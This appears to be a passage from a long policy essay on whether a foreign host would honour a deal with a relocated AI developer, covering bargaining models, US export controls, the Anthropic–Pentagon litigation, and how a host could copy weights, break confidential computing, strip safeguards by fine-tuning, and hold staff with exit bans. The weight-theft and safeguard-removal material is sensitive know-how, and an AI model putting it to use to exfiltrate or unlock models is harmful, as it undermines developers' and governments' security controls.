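Local allies can also help a project. Chile nationalized the copper companies Kennecott and Anaconda in 1971. According to Moran's study, as Eden and colleagues summarize it, Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing. The alliances did not prevent the seizure, though, and compensation would do little to make up for the host having a copy of an AI model. The arrival of other developers can weaken a project's position. Eden and Molot (2002),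 in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, point out that a second wave of foreign firms turns a two-sided relationship into a three-sided one. A host that sheltered two AI developers could do without one of them.

### Starting small and paying the host later

Thomas and Worrall also worked out the best self-enforcing agreement. If the host is too impatient or its share is too low, a contract with the same investment and the same host share every year survives only if the company invests less, so that there is less output to confiscate. They found that the company can do better by investing little at first, expanding over time and delaying its payments to the host.

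Suppose, as a simplified example, that a project produces $3 billion a year and pays the host $0.3 billion of it, and that a host that seizes the project gets one year's output and nothing afterward. With δ at 0.9, the payments are worth $3 billion to the host, the same as seizure. Now suppose the project instead pays nothing for three years and about $0.41 billion a year from then on. This promise is also worth $3 billion initially, but by the start of the fourth year, when payments are about to begin, it is worth $4.1 billion. The delay therefore lets the project expand to $4.1 billion of output a year without giving the host a reason to seize it.

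In Thomas and Worrall's model, investment expands until it reaches its efficient level or the host receives all the expected profits. The result also holds only if the host is not too risk-averse, because the host has to wait for its money.

The company's expected returns fall as the host's rise, which is the pattern Vernon noticed. But in this contract, both sides agreed to it from the beginning. Outsiders might see a tax that went from nothing to 10 percent in year four as a broken promise, even though the government was following the contract.

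A sheltered project would find this contract hard to offer. The host has to believe the project will still be there in year four, but the project left its last country over a dispute with the government. If the home state lifted its halt order in year three, the team might go home without having paid anything. A host that worried about this would ask for its money early, and early payments protect the project least. Starting small is also awkward for a company whose product depends on very large training runs.

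The contract could also provide for sudden success. Christensen summarizes a proposal by Eduardo Engel and Ronald Fischer to give the government a larger share of revenue when prices are unusually high. For an AI project, the equivalent would be a host share that rose after a breakthrough, when the host is most tempted to break its word. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counted as a breakthrough, and the project would have an incentive to play one down.

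### When the project's value grows

The basic condition for the host to keep its word assumed that the project was worth the same amount, V, every year. Suppose instead that its value grows at a rate g each year as long as the staff are willing. If the host keeps the deal, its share s is now worth

sV + δ(1+g)sV + δ²(1+g)²sV + … = sV/(1−δ(1+g)).

The sum is finite only if δ(1+g) is less than 1, so with δ at 0.9, growth has to stay below about 11 percent. If the host captures the project, growth stops, and capture is worth V + δφV/(1−δ), as before. The host does better by keeping its word if

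s ≥ (1−δ(1+g))(1+δφ/(1−δ)).

With δ at 0.9, φ at 0.5 and growth of 5 percent, the first bracket is 0.055 and the second is 5.5. The smallest share that deters capture is therefore about 30 percent, compared with 55 percent without growth.

The change can determine whether a deal is possible. In the earlier example, the founders could give the host at most a third of the earnings, far below the 55 percent it needed. If earnings grow by 5 percent a year, the $10 billion data centre brings in about $16.6 billion over five years, and the founders can give up almost 40 percent. Any share between 30 and 40 percent would then suit both sides.

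Growth restrains an impatient government much less. With δ at 0.5, the smallest share falls only from 75 percent to 71 percent. The growth also has to last. If it stopped after ten years, the patient host would need about 41 percent, slightly more than the founders could pay.

The main objection is that the staff may not be the source of the growth. If AI systems take over the research, the project's value may keep growing after capture, which is then worth

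V + φδ(1+g)V + φδ²(1+g)²V + …

and the condition becomes

s ≥ 1 − δ(1+g)(1−φ).

With the same numbers, the smallest share is about 53 percent, and almost all of the protection has disappeared.

| Surviving share after capture (φ) | No growth | 5% growth that needs willing staff | 5% growth that continues after capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 30% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 50% | 91% |

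The table assumes a patient host (δ = 0.9). How fast the project improves matters less than whether anyone else could keep improving it.

Nobody can know for certain, when the project moves, whether the host will keep needing it. Eaton and Gersovitz examined a similar situation in a version of their model where investors don't know how many skilled managers the host will have. The government finds out after the plant is built but before deciding whether to seize it. Expropriation never happens in their simpler model, but in this version it happens when the host turns out to have plenty of managers. AI systems that could do research would amount to a sudden supply of managers.

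Doubt alone could prevent a deal. If the host thought there was an even chance that growth would continue without the staff, it would need a share of about 42 percent, again more than the founders could afford. But an uncertain host also has a reason to wait, since it can keep collecting its share until it learns more. The project would probably learn first, because it would see its own systems taking over the work, and it would then have a strong motive not to tell the host.

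## The case that the home state's power matters more than the host's

A host's trustworthiness matters only if the project arrives with something worth taking. In its 2026 essay on relocation, Redwood Research doubts that a large American company would manage that. If the home state can stop the company from leaving, or let out only its staff, the founders may never have to decide whether to trust the host.

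Redwood Research considers a company that wants to escape US government leverage altogether. The company could not do this by renting American cloud servers from an office in Toronto, because Washington could give orders to the cloud provider. It would have to take chips, money and weights with it, and the government has a different kind of leverage over those.

### Chips, money and weights at the border

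AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. Redwood Research argues that a company shipping its own chips to its own building overseas would still be exporting them, and that the president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent exporters letters under these rules telling them they need a licence to ship semiconductors or chipmaking equipment to China.

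The existing rules would be harder to apply to a move to a friendly country. When Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had used those grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. To stop chips going to Norway, the government would probably have to write a new rule, which would take some time but would not need a vote in Congress.

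Redwood Research argues that the home state could cut off the project's money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the act's reach in similar terms. A company that leased foreign land or signed a foreign power contract would be making such transactions. A court might ask how an American company's own departure amounts to a threat from abroad, but Redwood Research notes that the government has interpreted "unusual and extraordinary threat" broadly. It also thinks the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs changes little, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction.

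The legal case is weakest for the weights. Redwood Research writes that moving the company's intellectual property would be illegal and lists weights among the things IEEPA could stop. But Harvard Law Review notes that the Berman Amendment bars the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", and a plaintiff has already argued that Anthropic's model qualifies. Weights also don't have their own entry on the export control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Mayer Brown describes the rule as unenforced instead, which makes no practical difference here.

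Taking weights abroad might therefore be legal until the government objected, but it can object very quickly. The June letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lawyers mainly disputed that a foreign customer receives an export by sending the model a question. The customer never sees the weights, and Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review accepts, however, that giving someone access to the weights probably releases controlled technology. The letter therefore had a stronger legal basis against a company taking its model abroad than against one serving foreign customers. While it was in force, the United States in effect banned taking two frontier models out of the country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but Commerce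 lifted the controls a week later.

### A departure nobody could hide

Redwood Research thinks it impossible for a frontier developer to leave before the government could act, since hundreds or thousands of staff would have to coordinate and the press would notice. It compares the news to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects public alarm to push the president into drastic measures. Cloud providers, banks, shipping firms and advisers would risk prosecution if they helped, so the company would have to organize the move almost alone. Even stolen weights might be detected, because a highly capable model that appeared abroad without a large training run would look suspicious.

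Redwood Research concedes that these measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. A company could abandon its American assets and start again, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could stop the company from buying new chips by threatening to cut off chipmakers' access to American equipment and software. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would also have to refuse the company, so it would struggle to pay salaries. The host would get some excellent researchers, but no current model and little means of training another.

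Sanctions of this kind would also make the host more likely to capture a project that had already left its home state. Suppose the project cannot replace its chips, so its yearly value falls by 20 percent a year whoever controls it. For a patient host (δ = 0.9) that would keep half the value after capture, the smallest share that deters capture rises from 55 percent to 64 percent. If nothing would survive capture, it rises from 10 percent to 28 percent. The host has less to lose by breaking its word because the project is losing value anyway, and the project has fewer places to go.

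A host might foresee all this and refuse to take the company. Redwood Research notes that the United States threatened allies to make them enforce its chip restrictions against China, and used secondary sanctions to make the EU comply with its measures against Iran.

One objection is that the Trump administration has been relaxed about selling chips abroad, even to China. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profit to American companies, whereas a departing developer would take its profits with it. The government can also tighten chip sales later, but would find it hard to bring back a company that had left. This reply is convincing if the president wants the company both to stay and to obey. If a court or a single state had ordered the halt, the president might not want to enforce it. He would still probably want the company in the United States, so he might fight the halt himself,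 which would give the company less reason to leave.

### Why allies cannot simply poach a developer

In early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic, some Europeans suggested that the company might move to Europe. In the March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht wanted allied countries to host more of the AI industry but thought such a move was hopeless, for two reasons.

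The first was computing power. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service on one American campus, with more capacity from Google. The EU's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI processors in total, about one for every 17 of Anthropic's. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt site in France, had only a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's planned gigafactories would not open before 2028.

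The second was money. Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. Leicht argued that if it moved, it would have to win over investors again and list on an exchange with much less capital. The company's long-term computing commitments have since made moving even harder.

Leicht was discussing a company that could keep training at home, which a halt order would prevent. A million American chips are worth much less to a developer that is barred from training on them, and a tenth as many abroad might look attractive. Leicht's argument remains strong if the order stops only new training, because the company could still sell its existing models from American data centres and would lose that income by leaving.

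He also doubted that a departed company could keep using American chips remotely, because the government could "quite easily" control remote access. But Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have it yet. Even so, the government might not need that power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes large cloud companies as possible "quasi-regulators", because Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the suspected weakness in Fable 5. Amazon also supplies Anthropic's chips, and a supplier that reports its customer to the government would be unlikely to defy the government for that customer after it had fled.

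### What an ally gains from a data centre on its soil

Leicht proposed that allied democracies gradually attract a sizeable minority of the developers' computing and business, with Washington's knowledge. One of his reasons is that physical assets give a host leverage. Countries that depend on American AI worry that a developer will cut them off. If some of the developer's computing is in the country, its government can respond by switching off the data centre. A country or bloc that could shut down a tenth of the world's capacity for running models could also raise prices everywhere, as oil producers can. He applies similar reasoning to staff, share listings and intellectual property.

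Leicht is describing hold-up from the host's side, as a benefit. He wants the leverage for the modest purpose of making developers honour their contracts. But a government that can shut down a data centre to enforce a contract can also do so to get better terms. His essay is good evidence that a well-intentioned host would want this power, but it offers little evidence of how often such a host would abuse it.

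He argues that a developer would agree because someone can shut down a data centre wherever it stands. The developer can only choose whether to leave everything with one government. Suppose each government has a 5 percent chance of closing the developer's sites in its country in a given year. With all its computing in one country, the developer has a 5 percent chance of losing everything. If it splits its computing equally between two countries that decide independently, that chance falls to 0.25 percent, but it has a 9.5 percent chance of losing exactly half.

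A sheltered project gets little of this protection. If it moves everything to a single host, that government can shut it down instead of its home state. If it splits itself between two hosts, its home state may put pressure on both at once, so the hosts' decisions are no longer independent. The argument applies better to a company that stays on good terms with its home state and keeps some of its computing elsewhere.

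### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A home state can press a developer hard even when the developer has made no attempt to leave. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department wanted to put Anthropic's Claude models on an internal platform. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026), Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and the company refused the department's request for wording that allowed "all lawful uses".

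The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Defense Department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

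Because the department had used two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She called the government's conduct "illegal and baseless", according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that her order permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

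On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person". The majority therefore did not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges accepted that a model refusing a task during a military operation could cost lives, and the dissenting judge would have required malice.

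On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force. TechRadar's report that the White House failed to make the label stick is true of only one of the two designations.

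Redwood Research takes Anthropic's dispute with the government as a sign of how much worse the reaction to a departure would be. That seems right about how angry the government would be, but the dispute is indirect evidence of its power to stop a company from leaving. Most of the harm came from lost sales to the government and its contractors, which a company that was already leaving might have been prepared to accept. Anthropic could also sue the government in independent courts and win half its case within six months. A developer that fled would give up access to such courts, which HavenCo did not have.

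The June controls put pressure on staff as well as sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American developers are foreign-born, and conclude that the order locked most of the engineers out of their own models. This is probably an overstatement, since the rules do not count US citizens or lawful residents as foreign nationals, wherever they were born. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions two weeks later. Even so, the episode showed that a home state can cut researchers off from their model while they still work there, and it might persuade some of them to work elsewhere.

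### Small teams, copied weights and other home states

Redwood Research's argument concerns companies with thousands of employees and millions of chips. But a team of twenty researchers can leave on ordinary flights, and American officials have not generally tried to stop such departures. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral. A team of twenty would be unlikely to match the leading companies for some time, but it might not need to take any weights because it could start from an open model. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the Chinese developer Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order.

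If a team takes a copy of its employer's model, the home state can use export law to punish the people but not to retrieve the copy. The host could easily make its own copy, and if it used the weights quietly in its ministries, it might never draw attention to them. The home state's power is therefore weakest where the host can capture the model most easily.

Home states other than the United States have fewer means of stopping a departure. The United States can threaten chipmakers and banks around the world because they depend on American technology and the American financial system. Britain or South Korea could not enforce a halt this way without Washington's help, and in practice neither could reach a developer that moved to the United States. Some governments instead stop people from leaving the country, as China did with founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore.

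An American company could also prepare for a departure years in advance by building data centres abroad while relations with Washington were good. The Biden administration's rule requiring companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States is no longer in effect. Redwood Research expects the government to react strongly to a gradual move too, and the company would still depend on American banks and suppliers. But chips that were already abroad when the halt order came would not have to cross a border, and the host could seize them as easily as any other chips on its territory.

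## Whether a host can take the weights and chips, and what they are worth to it

If the home state acts too late or not at all, the project may reach its host with the model and a full data centre. The host's gain from seizing them depends on φ, the share of the project's yearly value that survives capture. The host can copy the weights in minutes and run them for years, but newer models will soon outperform them. It can also seize the chips in a morning, but it can't make replacements.

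### Copying the weights

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes according to the chipmaker AMD (2026), somewhat more than the one terabyte that Barnett gives for the top open models. Moonshot stores most of K3's roughly 2.8 trillion weights at four bits (half a byte) each, which takes about 1.4 terabytes. Most of the rest comes from parts that need more precision.

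A 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is common in data centres, can move a terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 13 minutes. K3 would take 21 minutes.

A project can slow the copying of its weights by capping the traffic that leaves the building. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to send, and somebody might notice the transfer in that time. The cap is a sensible defence against a thief in another country, but the host can get around it by sending a technician with a drive or running its own cable from inside the building.

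Each group of chips that serves customers holds the whole model, so the host would need to reach only one group. If the project ran its model in groups of 64 chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips would hold about 1,560 copies.

If the host copied the weights, the project would still have its own copy and might notice only an unexplained server failure or an unscheduled maintenance visit. The host's ministries would probably already be customers of the project, so nobody would be surprised to find them using a very good model. Redwood Research's argument that a stolen model would be noticed because it would appear without a large training run therefore doesn't help here.

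### Encryption on a machine the host controls

A project would naturally encrypt its weights, but encryption works differently for stored files and for a running model. Encryption at rest scrambles the files on the drives, so a thief who takes a drive without the key cannot read them. A project could keep the keys in another country and send them only when a server starts. If police then broke in and the staff cut the power, the host could not read the weights from the drives.

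But a model can't run while its weights are encrypted, because the chips need the real numbers to calculate with. At some point the machine therefore holds both the weights and the key. Encryption in use is meant to protect the weights at that point. Its commercial form is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also issue a signed proof of which software it is running, called an attestation, and the project can withhold its keys until it receives that proof. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) lists sealed areas of this kind among the protections against model theft.

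The technology was designed mainly to hide cloud customers' data from the cloud company's software and its other customers. A host that controls the building is much harder to defend against. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access could use inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker could then use those keys to forge the proofs on which Nvidia's confidential computing relies. Intel and AMD do not promise that the technology will stop physical attacks.

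Barnett (2026) reaches a similar judgement when asking whether governments could trust sealed hardware to stop an AI developer from smuggling out its own model. He thinks weights could leak through side channels, which are physical signals that a chip gives off as it works, and that a developer would find extraction much easier than an outsider would. A host that owns the site is in a position close to the developer's.

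Encryption is still useful because it prevents casual copying by a curious official and forces the host to mount a deliberate technical operation on machines that the project's own staff maintain. It also means that a sudden raid would yield less than a slow, quiet effort. But a state willing to spend some months on the problem can probably get the weights, and it could more easily put pressure on whoever holds the keys. HavenCo lost its servers through that kind of pressure, without anybody breaking encryption.

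### Running a captured model

A host that has the weights also needs chips to run them. A model answers quickly only if its weights fit in the chips' own fast memory, and K3 is far too big for one chip. AMD fitted it onto a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, leaving nearly 30 percent of the memory free. The company ran the model on 1,319 school maths problems to check that it worked, but made no claims about speed.

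Running the model for real use takes more chips. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models, and its guide *Kimi-K3* (2026) gives eight recent chips as the minimum and recommends several servers for real traffic. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips joined by very fast links, because the model runs more efficiently that way.

| Chips | Source | Purpose |
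|---|---|---|
| 8 MI355X | AMD | Loading the model and checking that it gives correct answers |
| 8 GB300 or 8 MI355X | vLLM | Minimum for running the model |
| 16 H200, in two servers | vLLM | Running the model on older Nvidia chips |
| 64 or more | Moonshot AI | Efficient service to many users |

A government could afford the chips and power needed to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the capital cost of a cluster with 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power demand at 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same rates, 64 chips would cost $2 million to $3 million and draw about 100 kilowatts. A small buyer would pay more per chip, and a government that wanted the model in every ministry would need many groups of this size. The paper estimates that a country could build the infrastructure to run open or licensed models for its sensitive work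 for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is still a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

The host would also need software that fits the model. The usual method of reusing earlier calculations didn't work with K3's design, so Moonshot wrote new code for vLLM, and vLLM released a special version. Even then, K3 sometimes calls outside tools in a format that vLLM doesn't recognise, and the guide advises users to check the output and try again. Moonshot warns that if the surrounding software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the quality of its answers may become "highly unstable".

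These difficulties arise with a model whose developer wants the public to be able to use it well. A closed model has no public guide, and a host that had copied only the weights might spend weeks or months working out how to use them well. If it copied them from a running server, though, it would probably find the right software on the same machine. If it openly seized the whole site, it would get the documentation too.

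The weights also don't contain the means of making a successor. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains that the developers of most models marketed as open source publish the trained model but keep the process that produced it closed. That process includes the training data, the code that ran the training and the records of what failed. Some of this would be on the project's drives, so a full seizure would yield more than secretly copying the weights. It is unclear how far a government could get with those files but without the staff who wrote them.

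The host could change a captured model much more easily than replace it. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. So even if the project had firm rules against using its model for surveillance or weapons, the host's interior ministry could soon remove those limits from its copy. The host could also fit the copy to its own needs. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open model to a national language or a special field in the single-digit millions of dollars.

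### What capture adds to a free model

A host can download K3 today, so it doesn't need to betray a sheltered project to get a capable model. The project's weights are worth stealing only to the extent that they outperform the best free model, and that margin varies a lot by task.

In July 2026, the gap between Moonshot AI's K3 and two US models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was small for much ordinary work. K3's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, while Fable 5 scored 88.0 and Sol scored 88.8. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, Fable 5 scored 70.0 and Sol scored 73.0. These are Moonshot's own comparisons, and the company admits that users would still notice a gap.

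The margin was much larger for hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of K3, also from July, which tested models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most capable closed models were able to run code of their own choosing on an average of twenty of the flaws, and K3 on none. On a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to cross, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

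The evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, and Woodward and Rogoyski rightly add that ordinary customers don't get those versions. A host with the weights would get them, so the test without safeguards is the better measure of what capture is worth.

An intelligence service would gain far more from a stolen frontier model than a tax office would. Developers of closed models have released stronger ones since July, which has probably widened the gap between the best closed and open models, although open developers have also made progress.

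A host might also value its own copy of the weights as insurance against losing access to the model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the American order of June 2026 demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. A government that relies on a foreign model can lose it within days and has no contractual remedy. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep weights they have lawfully obtained, and the machines to run them, because no foreign government can switch them off. Their advice concerns open models, but a host could apply the same reasoning to the developer on its soil, whose model would be better than any open one.

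They also note that the supply of open models isn't guaranteed. China could restrict future generations, and reports in July suggested that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. If either happened, the free alternative would fall further behind the frontier each year, and the sheltered project's weights would become more tempting.

A host that secretly copied the weights would still have a reason to keep the team happy, because the copy wouldn't give it next year's model. But the copy would weaken the project's threat to leave. If the host then drove the project out, it would lose only the later models, not the current one as well. It would therefore have less reason to refrain from taking the rest openly.

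### Seized chips

The host can send police to the data centre or cut its power. A site that needs 130 megawatts or more can't replace the grid for long unless it has its own power station, which would also be on the host's land.

If the host cuts the power, it gains leverage over the project but can't use the cluster. Suppose the cluster cost $4 billion and will be obsolete in five years. It loses an average of about $67 million in value each month, whether or not it runs, and the project bears that loss during the dispute. If the host takes over the cluster, it bears the loss from then on.

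If 5 percent of the seized chips failed each year, an invented but plausible rate, and the host could get no new ones, 86 percent would still work after three years. The losses would matter more for training a frontier model than for running a finished one. Training ties together tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest, so the host would need engineers who could keep such a run going. Running a finished model takes a tiny part of the cluster, and the idle chips can supply spare parts, so a host that wanted only to run the captured model could lose nine chips in ten with little effect.

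The chipmakers can also withdraw support, which would end warranty repairs and help with faults that only the maker understands. Software is less of a problem, because much of it is public. AMD posted its program for running K3 on the day the weights came out, and anyone could download it, including a government with stolen AMD chips. Software will remain less of a problem only while the makers keep writing it for that generation of chips.

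A host that seizes the weights and chips would be limited mainly by its ability to replace them. Woodward and Rogoyski review the national AI programmes of 2026 and find no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and has an agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, and the chips and much of the expertise remain American.

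A host in that position would risk far more chips than it could seize. At the power demand given above, five gigawatts would run roughly three million chips, while a sheltered project might have 100,000. If Washington punished a seizure by ending chip exports, the host would lose about thirty chips for each one it took. Washington might not do that, because the project had defied an American order. Officials might be pleased to see it shut down, or might object only if the host kept the cluster running. A host willing to shelter the project may also have lost its American supply already, in which case the threat of a cutoff would not deter it.

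Smuggling could fill part of the gap. Gomes cites a network that shipped at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, that is 3,000 to 5,000 chips, enough for fifty or more of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends but only a small part of a training cluster.

Barnett wants governments to require new AI chips to prove their location in order to work, using a mechanism that the owner cannot switch off. As of 2026 this is a proposal for future chips, and those already in a host's data centre would not have the mechanism. It would also do less against capture than against smuggling, because chips in a seized data centre would still be at the address they were sold to. To stop a host from using them, the maker would need a way to refuse service to a new owner at the same address,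 and the chips would have to stop working without regular authorization. A project that agreed to this would give the maker, and whichever government has authority over the maker, the power to switch off its computers.

Meanwhile, a seized cluster falls behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and by 3.5 a year since 2020. If that continued for two years, a cluster that could train a leading model when it was seized could then support a training run costing only a sixth to a twelfth as much as a leading one. Growth may slow as power and money run short, but 100,000 chips are already less than a fifth of the 550,000 or so at Colossus 2, the largest site that Woodward and Rogoyski mention.

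### How long a captured model stays useful

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the computing needed halves roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Barnett gives estimates from 3 to 60 a year, so the rate is not well known. At Woodward and Rogoyski's rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train when the host captured it would cost about $125 million to match two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. At a factor of 60 a year, matching it would cost about $17 million after one year.

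This is bad for a host that hoped to sell access to the captured model, because its customers could soon buy an equally good model from a much smaller company or download one.

The decline is relative, though, because a model keeps its abilities when a competitor releases a better one. An interior ministry that takes a model to read intercepted messages, translate them and pick out names would get the same work from it in the third year as in the first. The ministry would want a newer model, but most of its citizens are not upgrading their own technology in response, so the old one would still work.

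Hacking falls between selling access and reading messages, because defenders adapt. In March 2026 results reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. By that measure, a model captured in autumn 2024 would have been far behind the best public model by spring 2026. A model's usefulness also depends on how well its targets are defended. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations and left 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to the model. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and campaigns like this one exploited unpatched systems and default passwords. Many organisations will still have those weaknesses in 2028, so a model from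 2025 will still be of some use against them.

The speed of this decline changes the bargain, as in the earlier example of a captured project that lost half its value every year. Suppose, more generally, that after an open seizure the captured assets keep a fraction r of their remaining value each year. Capture is then worth

V + δrV + δ²r²V + … = V/(1−δr),

and the host does better by keeping its word if its share of the yearly value satisfies

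s ≥ (1−δ)/(1−δr).

If a patient host, with δ at 0.9, wants to sell access, and the assets lose value as fast as the cost of matching them falls, r is about 0.35 and a 15 percent share is enough to deter capture. If the host wants the model for its police, it needs 36 percent when r is 0.8. When r is 0.95 it needs 69 percent, which no project could pay. These values of r are guesses, but their order is probably right. The host that wants money has the least to gain from seizure and would also be the easiest to satisfy with taxes.

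All of this assumes that a captured model only becomes more outdated. But as Barnett points out, a model that can automate AI research could drive rapid progress simply by running, and r might then rise above 1. The project would have the strongest reason to guard such a model closely, but the model would have the same protections, on machines in the same building, and its weights would take about as long to copy.

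## Whether a host can hold the staff, and whether it needs them

A captured model goes out of date, and only researchers, or machines that can do their work, can produce the next one. Almost any state that controls its borders can stop a few hundred people from leaving, but it is harder to say how much useful work it would get out of them.

### How a state keeps people in

The simplest way to hold staff is an exit ban. The state puts their names on a list, and airport officers stop them from leaving the country. They can still live at home and go to the office, which suits a government that wants the work to continue.

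A Chinese State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the commerce ministry or another department stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export control or technology transfer rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Ning Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, points out that these bans have no fixed time limit, while bans for passport fraud or for endangering national security abroad last six months to three years.

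Officials normally have to give written reasons for a ban and explain how to appeal. They can withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people will learn of a ban at passport control. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that officials can ban people without a charge, a court or a defence for what they did abroad.

Most of a sheltered team would be foreigners in the host country, and the new exit bans apply to Chinese citizens. But CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade security body, points to an older Chinese law that lets officials refuse exit to foreigners who are suspects or defendants in criminal cases, and suggests that it could apply to foreigners who break export rules. The Financial Express reports that decrees from April 2026 let Beijing impose exit bans on employees of foreign companies involved in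 enforcing foreign sanctions against China. An employee could therefore be barred from leaving because of something the employer did.

A host with no such decrees could open a criminal case, and a tax or data protection charge would be enough. Courts in many countries take a defendant's passport as a condition of bail, so prosecutors don't have to win to keep the defendant in the country while the case is open.

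The state can also work through the employer. Private Chinese AI companies have asked top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, reports that certain founders, researchers and executives need official approval before travelling abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country rather than their seniority. A researcher whose family has to stay behind will usually come back, and by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites another Bloomberg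 report.

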